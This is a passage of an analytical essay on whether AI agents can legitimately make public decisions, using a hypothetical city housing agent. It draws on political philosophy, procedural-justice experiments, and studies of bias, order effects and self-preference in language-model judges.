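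Stone and Mittelstadt object that shared reasons often can't settle a question. Rawls meant them for fundamental questions such as freedom of speech, where people agree on enough to reach an answer. But anyone who designs a program to predict reoffending has to decide how many harmless people to lock up to stop one dangerous person. Reasonable people disagree about that, partly because they disagree about how prison affects mental health and job prospects. Public reason might work better for systems that have become part of the basic structure of society, or that affect only a group with many shared beliefs, such as a profession. It can also rule out some designs even when it can't choose among the rest. For example, the city couldn't expect every reasonable resident to accept a preference for members of the mayor's church.

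Democratic authorisation does best, because it works even when people disagree. On this theory, the problem with power is that it lets some people decide for others, and the solution is to give everyone equal influence over collective decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt don't claim that this will make the results fairer. They answer three objections:

- **It would need direct democracy.** Elected representatives have more influence than their voters, so equal influence seems to require millions of people to vote on every system. Kolodny's solution is to make representatives beholden to the public, through free elections fought on clear policies and through ways to contest what they do in office.
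- **Voters lack the expertise.** Legislatures authorise companies to sell insurance, set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, but they don't decide individual premiums. They could likewise set general rules for automated systems and leave the technical decisions to experts.
- **Real democracies are unequal.** Rich people have more influence than poor people everywhere. But legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can still provide some of it.

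The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks. Stone and Mittelstadt worry about developers because choices that appear technical are often policy choices. For example, no legislature will have voted on how an agent reads an incomplete form. If lawmakers leave all such choices to experts, the developer keeps much of the power that was supposed to need authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt's cautious optimism therefore seems more justified for a council choosing its own agent than for a developer selling the same agent to 50 cities. Even in the council's case, applicants who aren't citizens may have no vote.

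### Why people's own judgement matters

Elections don't confer much legitimacy if voters can't form their own views. Rubel and colleagues argue that a policy can be legitimate because people chose it democratically, because it is good and people have sound reasons to believe so, or through a mixture of the two. The stronger the evidence for a policy, the less democratic support it needs. Either way, people have to use their own judgement, and a system that prevents this undermines the process that could have made it legitimate.

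One of the main examples Rubel and colleagues use is PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen and draws red boxes on a map for police to patrol. When police in Santa Cruz, California, tried it in July 2011, there were 27 per cent fewer burglaries than in the previous July. But burglary rates change for many reasons, and a RAND Corporation study of a similar system found no statistically significant effect on crime overall. In some cities, officers stayed inside the boxes, and there is evidence that this slowed their response to emergencies. Rubel and colleagues therefore ask both whether the program works and whether the police use it because they have good evidence that it does.

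A city that bought its housing agent based on a sales pitch would fail this test, even if the agent later halved the number of mistakes. That seems harsh for the first allocation but fair by the second, because by then the city has had time to check how well the agent works.

Many proceduralists would think the theory requires too little of a faultless agent. Under the theory, if all 1,000 applicants know that the agent makes no mistakes, it needs hardly any democratic support. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) would object. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, they complain that writing on how to democratise AI rarely explains why anyone should do it, and that the explanations it does give often appeal to better results. If results were the only reason to consult people, a developer that could get equally good results alone would have no reason to consult anyone.

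Wielinga and Buijsman give two reasons of their own, both based on how people should relate to one another. The first draws on experiments in which people care about having a say and about whether decision-makers take their needs seriously. This reason is fairly weak on its own, because the experiments mostly measure perceived legitimacy. The second uses the philosopher Iris Marion Young's definition of domination, in which some people determine the conditions under which others act, and those others have no such influence over them. Wielinga and Buijsman mention Dutch municipalities, where civil servants could develop algorithms without a policy decision by elected politicians. They say that a decision by an elected government would remove the domination, but that the system could still oppress groups whose views got no proper hearing.

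Himmelreich objects that the institutions using AI already had their power. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that social media and search engines have their enormous influence only because of their algorithms. This answer doesn't apply to the housing agent, since the city allocated flats for years without one. The Dutch example is more useful because the complaint there is about who chose the system.

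Consultation can also become exploitation. If the city expects homeless families to spend their evenings explaining homelessness to its software team without pay, it benefits from work that may not help the families. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying people who take part.

### Is it wrong for a machine to judge people?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) object to the machine itself, whereas the objections so far have been to the people behind an AI agent. They argue that people who judge others should be open to judgement in turn, an ideal they call role-reversibility. A jury's verdict is a form of self-rule because a juror could one day be a defendant, but an AI judge will never stand trial. They would allow robot jurors only when there are robot defendants. Their argument is meant to hold even if machines judge better than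 people do, so it would still apply if software cured the courts of bias and arbitrariness, as many legal scholars believe it can, according to Jotwell's review of the paper.

A follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) gives the best reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them in another way. One such end is presumably to stop judges from making the law harsh for other people and easy for themselves. An agent that will never need a flat has no reason to do that. The reply is weaker if what matters is that people govern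 themselves, because an agent isn't one of the people. But residents could still govern themselves by choosing the rules the agent applies, knowing that they might need a flat one day.

The argument is much stronger for criminal trials than for housing. A judge can show mercy to a thief without punishing anyone else more, but a housing official who shows mercy to one applicant denies another a flat. The old housing officials may also have had secure jobs and homes, in which case they could have swapped places with the applicants only in theory.

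*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) gives a different argument against AI judges, which is that their outputs rest on correlations rather than on the rationales a valid judgment needs. This would apply equally to an official who refused people on a statistical hunch, so it is an objection to how the decision is made rather than to AI itself.

### When a fair procedure produces a terrible decision

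Suppose the council holds open meetings, listens to everyone, and then votes to put families with a disabled child at the bottom of the list because adapting flats is expensive. The agent applies this rule without error. Every family gets a hearing, where an official confirms that the child is disabled. If only procedure matters, these families have no more reason to reject the result than anyone else who loses a vote.

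A pure proceduralist can try to build limits into the procedure. If voting is valuable because it treats people as equals, then a vote to treat some of them as inferior undermines the justification for voting. This is a good answer in the case of the families with disabled children, but it doesn't help when a decision is disastrous without singling anyone out. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter considers an elected government that fails to protect its population from climate change. The result is terrible even if everyone had an equal say in electing that government.

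Many philosophers therefore hold mixed views, which require something of both the procedure and the results. In Peter's view, as Rubel and colleagues discuss it, a legitimate decision has to reflect what should happen when the evidence makes that clear enough. When the evidence doesn't, the decision has to settle citizens' conflicting claims fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jürgen Habermas thinks that public deliberation can make decisions legitimate only because citizens expect its results to be reasonably good. Ahn denies that a transparent and user-friendly process can make up for results that disadvantage one group over a long period.

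These views can disagree about the same rule. For Peter, the rule about disabled children would be illegitimate if there was clear enough evidence that it was wrong. Estlund judges the procedure by how well it usually does. A bad rule might therefore still bind people, as an honest jury's mistaken verdict does, unless the injustice was extreme.

Under every mixed view, someone must also decide when a result is too bad to accept. People disagree about that too, though they tend to disagree less about extreme cases. Residents who disagree about need and waiting time might nearly all agree that a child's wheelchair shouldn't count against the family. The city could write a few limits like that into its rules before the agent starts work, and have a court, not the council, decide whether an allocation has broken them.

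## Does being heard make a decision more acceptable?

Philosophers disagree about whether the city still owes the 900 refused applicants a hearing if an AI agent allocates the 100 flats without a mistake. Psychologists have studied whether people value a hearing that can't change the decision. Their experiments show what people want from a hearing and how easily a poor one can satisfy them. The experiments can't settle what the city owes the applicants, because they measure perceived legitimacy.

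### Control or standing?

Research on procedural justice, meaning how fair people think a decision process is, began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker. In *Procedural Justice* (1975), they reported experiments with mock disputes. In some, each side presented its own evidence, as in an American trial, while in others an investigator working for the judge collected it. People tended to think the first procedure was fairer, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker distinguished control over the decision, which people give up when they go to a judge, from control over the process, which they keep if they can put their own case. They thought people wanted control over the process mainly because it gave them some influence over the result.

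Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the group-value model, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). In this model, people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they take how authorities treat them as evidence of that standing. An official who listens to a housing applicant treats that person as a resident whose views count, which could matter to the applicant even if they don't get a flat.

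Letting people speak only after a decision has been made can help separate the two explanations. If people want a voice only for the influence it brings, speaking afterwards should have no value to them, but it should still have some if they also want a voice as a sign of standing. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set a work goal for 179 students. Some students had no say, some gave their opinion before the experimenter decided, and some gave it only afterwards. Students who spoke before the decision rated the process as fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no say.

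Being able to speak therefore made the process seem fairer even when it was too late to change the decision. Students who spoke afterwards might still have felt that they had some control, so Lind and colleagues measured this feeling and adjusted for it statistically. The effect of voice shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

The comparison between early and late voice is confounded. The experimenter lowered the goal only for the students who spoke beforehand, so they may have given higher ratings because their task was easier. This doesn't affect the comparison between late voice and no voice. The statistical adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of people's sense of control, because a questionnaire measures that sense imprecisely.

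Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested the control explanation in another way in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which they would prefer to have evaluate them. The systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants, and some let a rejected applicant ask for a person to review the case. Offering this review raised the chance that job seekers would choose a system by about 16 percentage points on average, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three points in this effect across the range of error rates. If job seekers wanted the review only to correct mistakes, the effect should have been larger for systems that made three times as many.

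This is evidence against a pure control explanation, but it isn't decisive. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so mistakes were a concern with every system. The descriptions also didn't say how often a review succeeded. Someone comparing two systems on six features may not work out that a review is more useful when mistakes are common.

People may also want some control but care little how much they get. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them much.

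### When speaking makes things worse

Inviting people to speak can also backfire, because it gives them a reason to expect a response. The psychologist Robert Folger described a "frustration effect", in which people who speak up and then see nothing change become more dissatisfied than if they had never had a say.

Suppose the city invites every applicant to record a statement for the housing agent. The 900 who get nothing apply again the next year, record another statement and receive the same letter. By then, the invitation may annoy them more than not being asked at all. The students in the 1990 experiment spoke once, about a task that would soon be over, so they had much less time to become frustrated.

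People who dislike a decision also tend to doubt that anyone listened. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2016), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians were considering a more liberal immigration policy. In one version the politicians decided without much public debate, and in another they said they had followed a wide debate closely. This kind of listening raised people's willingness to comply by 1.2 points on a 0–10 scale, about a third of the effect of getting the decision they wanted. But people who disliked the decision rated the politicians 1.2 points less responsive than people who liked it, even when the politicians had behaved the same way.

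Esaiasson and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real dispute. A Swedish council wanted to reorganise its schools, parents protested, and the council agreed to a compromise that spared the schools of about half the protesters. Of the 214 people in the study, 95 per cent had disliked the original plan, and 47 per cent were satisfied with the new policy. They had all watched the same process, but those who disliked the result were hard to convince that the politicians had paid attention to them.

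This is a problem for a city that has to refuse nine applicants in ten, because the refused applicants are the people it most needs to convince and the least likely to believe their statements counted. It also makes a satisfaction survey a poor way to check whether the agent took account of what people said, because many refused applicants would say it hadn't, whether or not it had.

### Where people expect less of a say

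Much of the research on voice comes from Western countries, where people are used to having a say. Cultures differ in "power distance", the extent to which people see unequal power as natural or desirable. Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Procedural Justice*, asked students to imagine working under a new manager who either consulted staff during a reorganisation or just announced decisions. On a five-point scale, the Americans' commitment to the company averaged 3.57 with consultation and 2.63 without it. Among students in China, where power distance was higher, the averages were 3.60 and 3.27. The lack of consultation therefore reduced the Americans' commitment by nearly three times as much.

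The contrast was smaller between Americans and Mexicans. On a seven-point scale, the lack of voice reduced commitment by 1.51 points among Americans and 1.01 among Mexicans.

Brockner and colleagues attribute these differences to people's beliefs about power rather than their nationality. The Mexican comparison supports this, because students' own beliefs about power still predicted their reactions after the analysis allowed for their country. The Chinese comparison is less clear, since neither country nor beliefs made a significant difference to the effect of voice once the analysis included both. The Chinese students also saw less difference in how much the two managers involved staff. They rated the manager who consulted nobody 2.90 out of five, compared with 1.60 from the Americans. In earlier studies, Lind, Tyler and Yuen Huo had found that voice and fairness were as closely related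 in cultures with high power distance as in those with low.

If the cultural difference is real, a city whose residents expect little say could hold no hearings and lose little support, but that doesn't mean it would owe them less. An applicant with a mistake in their file needs a chance to correct it, whether or not they grew up expecting one. Brockner and colleagues think people object to a lack of voice mainly when it violates their culture's norms, and those norms can be unjust.

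### A hearing before an AI judge

If people value being heard as a sign of their standing, a hearing before a machine might do little for them, because a machine has no opinion of anyone. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tests this with experiments from 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Americans read about a man who asks a human or an AI judge for a refund on a camera, for bail or for a lighter sentence, and always loses. In some versions he gets a hearing first. If the judge is an AI, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm.

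In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, the AI judge scored about half a point lower than the human judge for fairness on a seven-point scale, and a hearing added about 0.3 points on average. The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people. A hearing raised the human judge's score from about 4.59 to 4.95, and the AI judge's from about 4.08 to 4.30. The hearing seemed to raise the human judge's score slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

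A hearing therefore reduced the AI judge's disadvantage from about 0.52 points to 0.29, but only compared with a human judge who didn't give one. When both gave a hearing, the gap was at least as wide as when neither did. So it matters whether the people the AI replaces gave hearings. If the old housing officials decided from the files without meeting applicants, an agent that interviewed every applicant might seem almost as fair as they did. An AI judge in a criminal court would have no such advantage, because defendants there already get hearings.

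Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why people preferred the human judge. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, even though the text described both judges as highly accurate. The belief that John had less opportunity to put his case to the AI accounted for only 2 per cent. These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions, but they suggest that people rated the AI judge lower more because they expected it to make mistakes than because they thought John had less chance to be heard.

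But participants in the experiment were told that the hearing allowed the algorithm to evaluate John's credibility and emotions. Whether an algorithm can do that is the hardest question, and a real applicant would have to take the answer on trust. The participants were also judging someone else's hearing, with nothing of their own at stake.

People may not be very demanding about who listens, either. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 people in which a human judge sometimes had the final say over an algorithm's recommendation. Giving a judge the final say closed the fairness gap even when the judge barely scrutinised the recommendation, though only partly among Black liberals. A city could probably make its agent seem much fairer by having an official glance at the list and sign it, but that wouldn't help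 an applicant whose statement the agent had ignored.

### Being interviewed by an AI

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an AI instead of reading about someone who did. The 181 participants, all in the United States, voted on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

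About half of the participants had already done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. About half saw a display of where other participants stood on each proposal, with recordings of those people talking about their experiences. Some had both, some had one and some had neither, so the researchers could estimate each effect separately.

The AI interview made participants feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations. It had no clear effect on whether they trusted the decision or would comply with it. Seeing other people's experiences increased participants' understanding of how the group had reached the decision (by 0.77 standard deviations) and their trust (by 0.71). It also seemed to make them more willing to comply, but that effect was smaller (0.34) and less certain.

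So people can feel heard without becoming more willing to accept a decision. In a follow-up conversation, one person who had been interviewed but hadn't seen the display said that when a vote went the right way "they must have listened", but that a loss would have felt like not being heard. The Swedish parents seem to have reasoned similarly.

The interview also weakened the effect of the display. Seeing other people's experiences raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who hadn't had the interview, but only by about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested in the process, so they reacted more negatively when it went against them. This closely resembles Folger's frustration effect.

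Each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the interview on trust. The AI also only collected opinions, and losing a simulated vote matters much less than losing a flat. The researchers had fixed the result in advance and selected the people on display so that their average opinion matched it. This was a reasonable way to run the experiment, but participants still came to trust the process, which is a good reason not to treat trust as evidence that a process deserves it.

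AI interviews solve a practical problem. Hearing 1,000 housing applicants for 45 minutes each would take one official 750 hours, or about 100 working days. Fulay and colleagues collected more than 90 interviews in two days. But if voice matters as a sign of standing, an interview might be less valuable when it takes the city so little effort. The city gives up 45 minutes of an official's time when the official hears an applicant, but almost nothing when an agent does. That may not bother an applicant who mainly wants to correct a mistake, but it could matter a great deal to one who wants to know whether the city takes them seriously.

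### What would an agent have to do to hear someone?

Courts have an old principle, *audi alteram partem*, that a decision-maker must hear the other side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) apply it to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots and many agents. They argue that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker who hasn't already made up their mind, as well as a chance to speak. But a decision-maker can also be too easily persuaded, like a judge who always sides with the most convincing advocate instead of deciding the case on its merits.

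At a minimum, what applicants tell the housing agent must be able to change who gets a flat. An agent doesn't meet this requirement if it interviews people and then ranks them only by income and family size, however attentive its questions seem. It also doesn't meet it if it interviews people after the city has handed over the keys to all 100 flats.

Whether an applicant's statement affected a decision is easier to check with an AI agent than with an official. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen and colleagues, quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that you can't reliably test human judges by asking them to decide the same case twice. A city can test an agent this way by running the applicant's file once with the statement and once without it.

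Suppose a mother's statement explains that her son has started using a wheelchair since the doctor wrote the letter on file. To test whether the statement affects the AI's decision, the city runs the file 20 times with it and 20 times without it, keeping everyone else's file the same. Repeated runs are necessary because an AI system can give different answers to the same question, as Privacy International found when a recruitment algorithm scored identical CVs differently. If the family gets a flat in 16 runs with the statement and three without it, the statement almost certainly made a difference. If the family gets a flat in three runs either way, there is no sign that it did.

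But getting the same result without her statement wouldn't prove that the agent had ignored it. A more recent letter in the file might already mention the wheelchair, so removing her statement would change nothing even if the agent had given it proper weight. Or the family's claim might be too weak to get them a flat even when the wheelchair is taken into account. Rerunning a real case therefore doesn't show whether a statement should have changed the result.

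The city therefore also needs test files for which it knows the right answer. In one, the statement could add a fact that should move the family up the list under the council's criteria, such as the date of an eviction, and a good agent would change its ranking. In another, the statement could repeat what is already in the file in more moving language, which should not affect the ranking.

Suttle and Lillis use a related method for questions without an agreed answer. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed. Some AI models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and other models acted as judges. The facts of each case stayed the same, so any tendency to side with the better advocate showed how persuadable the AI judge was. Suttle and Lillis also changed the order of the arguments, in case a model favoured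 one side because of where its argument appeared.

An AI agent that is too easily persuaded is a particular problem when applicants compete for a fixed number of flats, because a family that gets onto the list with a well-written statement displaces another. Families who write fluently, or who know how to get a chatbot to write for them, would gain at the expense of those who struggle with the language. Letting every applicant make a statement could therefore make the allocation less fair than deciding from the forms alone.

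Applicants can't run these tests, so the city or an independent auditor would have to. The auditor might report that statements had moved 12 families onto the list and therefore 12 others off it. This would be better evidence that the agent takes account of what people say than a survey of how applicants felt about their interviews. An applicant who still doubted that their own statement had counted could ask to see the results for their file with and without it.

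## Can an AI agent be neutral, and be seen to be?

Rerunning one applicant's file can show that her statement affected the decision, but not that the same statement would have affected the decision for another family. That depends on whether the agent is neutral, meaning that it decides by consistent rules, without bias or a stake in the result. An agent can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so the city needs to test each separately.

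### The parts of neutrality

In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules for judging whether a procedure is fair. Two of them, consistency and bias suppression, come closest to neutrality, but a city can test its housing agent against all six.

| Rule | What it requires | A test for the housing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Run the same files again, in a different order |
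| Bias suppression | No favouritism or outside interests | Change the applicant's name and nothing else |
| Accuracy | Decisions of good quality | Include files with a known right answer |
| Correctability | A way to put wrong decisions right | Plant a mistake and see whether an appeal finds it |
| Representation | A part in the process for those affected | Run a file with and without the applicant's statement |
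| Ethicality | Respect for general moral standards | Check whether the agent misleads applicants or pries into their lives |

Tom Tyler, who developed the group-value model of voice with Allan Lind, divides the elements of fairness differently in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*. He says voice and neutrality concern how fairly an authority makes decisions, while respect and trust concern how fairly it treats people. Trust here means believing that the authority has good motives.

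Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), asked 652 Chicago residents about a recent experience with the police or courts, and estimated how much different criteria contributed to their view of the procedure. The officials' apparent effort to be fair contributed most, with a weight of 0.30, followed by honesty at 0.23. Bias in the officials' behaviour had a weight of only 0.07, and consistency, at 0.04, made no clear difference.

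The result for consistency was surprising because four earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion. Tyler suggests that most people don't know how the police treat others in a similar situation, so they judge the official's motives instead. Consistency did matter somewhat more to people who had a bad outcome. The survey can't establish causation, and people who felt well treated may have credited the officials with good motives afterwards. But *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* also found that whether the public sees courts as legitimate depends more on whether judges seem trustworthy and concerned than on whether they act neutrally and let people give their side.

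An AI agent should be good at treating applicants consistently, but those it refuses can't see how it treated anyone else. People look for an effort to be fair, and it's doubtful that an agent makes one. Applicants can still ask how hard the city tried to be fair, for example whether it tested the agent before using it. This may be part of why job seekers say they value bias audits.

### The case for the agent

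Human decision-makers get tired, do favours and differ from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) matched similar bail cases that had gone to different judges. The judges made the same decision in only about 50 to 60 per cent of them, and tossing coins would have produced agreement in about 50 per cent. Similar cases aren't identical, so some of the differences may have been justified, but whether a defendant was released seems to have depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

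The housing agent applies one model and one set of instructions to all 1,000 files, and it has no relatives on the waiting list. The old officials gave 20 flats to the wrong applicants, some perhaps as favours. The agent gives 10 to the wrong applicants, but none as favours unless somebody at the city wrote one into its instructions. The city can also test the agent on thousands of invented files, more than any official would agree to work through, before it decides real families' cases.

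Even-handedness of this kind is popular. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated every demographic group alike, one that favoured historically privileged groups, or one that favoured historically marginalised groups. People of all political leanings, races and genders liked the even-handed algorithm and condemned the one that favoured privileged groups, but they disagreed about the one that favoured marginalised groups. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as the even-handed algorithm, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured privileged groups.

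So a city can expect broad support for an agent that ignores group membership. If the city instead gave extra weight to families from groups that private landlords have long turned away, residents would disagree about whether this corrected a bias or introduced one.

### The same file and a different answer

Most measurements of consistency come from tests in which a language model reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one. Choosing between two families is a very different task, but both involve comparing pieces of text against a standard.

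Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine companies in this way, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They showed the models each pair of answers in both orders, so a model unaffected by order would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of this. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was about 8 points away, and a small model, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 points away. None of the models showed much preference for longer answers, which had been a serious bias in 2023.

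Repeating a test isn't enough to reveal a bias towards answers in a particular position. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts each time Norman and colleagues asked, although the order of the answers strongly affected both. A model that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time if the order stays the same.

A model can also have little order bias and still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the least order bias of the 21 models. But in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), it judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with identical inputs and the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. It contradicted itself on 10 of the pairs, and on those 10, about a third of the repeats disagreed. The overall winner was the same every time. That is reassuring for someone ranking chatbots, but it doesn't help a family whose own case came out differently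 on a second run.

Averages can hide order effects too. MiniMax-M2.7 was only 2 points from even in the tests by Norman and colleagues, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the model changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The two tests used different material, but the results are compatible, because the average stays near a half if about as many verdicts switch towards the first answer as towards the second.

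The unstable verdicts are also less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four AI judges on questions with a reference answer. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed matched the reference 60 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 47 to 51 per cent for those that changed, which is about as good as guessing. The city should expect a similar pattern among the files closest to the cut-off, where the hundredth family gets a flat and the next one doesn't.

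The order of a long list may also bias an agent's choices. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing from as many as 160 options tended to pick ones near the beginning, even when the researchers reversed the numbering. An official may neglect the 900th file because of tiredness, and an agent that reads all the files at once might neglect it for a different reason. If an agent with this bias allocated flats from an alphabetical list, applicants whose names come early in the alphabet would have a better chance of getting one.

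This can be reduced. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model ranks job candidates substantially better when it is asked several times, with the candidates in a new random order each time. The city could do the same, or have the agent score each file separately. If two families still swap places from run to run, the agent does not consistently judge either one's claim to be stronger. An open lottery between them would then be better than letting the order of the files decide, because each family would know it had an equal chance.

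The wording of the instructions matters as well as the order. A model might rank some families differently when told to "put the neediest first" than when told to "rank by housing need", even though the two sound equivalent to an official. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that stronger models' verdicts varied less with the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, points out that measuring how much a model's written answers change with the prompt doesn't show how much its verdicts change when it picks from a few fixed options. The city would have to test its own agent with its own instructions.

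### Whose writing and whose name?

An AI agent may favour one applicant over another who gives it the same facts in different prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several models produce their own versions. When the same models then chose between the versions, most strongly favoured their own, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

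Finding out which model the employer uses may not be necessary. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. On products, the models chose GPT-4's description 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for human judges. But a model was only about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a text it had written itself, a difference that could be due to chance. The models in both studies are now old, but the main disadvantage seems to fall on people who do their own writing, whichever model reads it.

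A family could therefore miss out on a flat because the mother wrote her own letter. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller, less biased models. It might be safer for the city to extract the facts from every letter and rank the families on those, though the extraction could lose something important.

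Bias between demographic groups has changed in newer language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models each judge 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured the White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment on 108 large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, none significantly favoured White-sounding names, four showed no clear gap, and most favoured Black-sounding names by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 points.

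Names can affect many decisions even when the gap between groups is small. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions about the two applicants in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. The applicant with the Black-sounding name got the better decision in about 9 per cent of pairs and the applicant with the White-sounding name in about 6 per cent, which leaves the 3-point gap. Some of these differences may be random, since the setting Gao and colleagues used to make decisions repeatable doesn't always work. Either way, thousands of applicants got a different decision from someone with the same qualifications, and an audit that reported only the gap between groups would miss most of them.

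Results from one setting may not carry over to another. Ten of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that studies disagree. It suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job advertisements. An audit that found no bias in hiring accountants would therefore give a housing department very little evidence that an agent would be neutral in its own decisions about housing.

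The city also has to decide what equal treatment means when one group's cases are harder to judge. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in two racial groups. Participants usually preferred equal accuracy for both. But when they learned that models trained separately on each group differed in accuracy, they often thought it fairer to keep the difference, unless they blamed it on poor data. Most had a technical background, so the public might disagree. Suppose the housing agent misreads more letters from recent immigrants. That would seem much less excusable if it happened because the developer had trained it on too few such letters.

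### Whose interests does the agent serve?

A judge's salary doesn't depend on who wins, but an AI agent usually works for a principal, the person or organization whose goals it pursues. The principal often gains or loses from the agent's decisions.

Suppose the city is paying £3,000 a month for a hotel room for each of some homeless families, while others sleep on relatives' floors at no cost to the city. An instruction to "make good use of the budget" might lead the agent to move the hotel families up the list, ahead of people in greater need. It would do this consistently and without prejudice, so the tests with reordered files and changed names would not detect it. To detect it, the city would have to remove the hotel bills from the files and see whether the ranking changed. If the council thinks cost should matter, it can include cost in the published criteria, so that residents can object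 to it.

The old officials worked for the city too, but a manager who wanted 12 of them to favour the hotel families would have had to tell all 12, and one might have refused or gone to a newspaper. With an agent, the manager can change how all 1,000 files are handled by editing one line of text, and few people need to know.

People expect a private employer using an AI agent to be impartial between applicants, but not between an applicant's interests and its own. A more serious problem arises when the agent decides a claim against its own principal, such as whether an insurer must pay. Neutrality then requires separating the agent from the people who would bear the cost, which is hard if they also write its instructions.

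Developers may also have a stake. A company that sells both a writing assistant and a screening agent would profit if the agent favoured the assistant's work. Żatuchin found no clear sign of this in five older models, although the test would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 3 percentage points.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose the same 100 deserving families apply to the housing lists of five neighbouring cities, and each city wrongly refuses 10 of them. If the cities make their mistakes independently, a family's chance of being refused by all five is one in 100,000, so every family will almost certainly get at least one offer. If all five use the same agent, and it misreads the same 10 doctors' letters each time, 10 families get no offer from any city.

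Both cases have 50 wrongful refusals, and an auditor who visited one city at a time would report the same error rate in each. Yet the second case is much worse for the 10 families. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one arbitrary decision may not wrong anybody, but an arbitrary rule wrongs people when it shuts the same people out of a wide range of opportunities.

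Hiring may be close to this already. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. If that is roughly right, a candidate whom the software misjudges could face the same mistake at many large employers, although employers may set up the software differently.

Buying from different developers would help less than it seems to. In Żatuchin's analysis, models from several companies chose AI-written text over human text, so someone who writes their own applications might do badly with all of them. One advantage of shared software is that a developer who finds the mistake can correct it for all five cities at once. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a family refused by all five cities can't tell whether its claims were weak or the software misread a letter.

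### Two families with the same points

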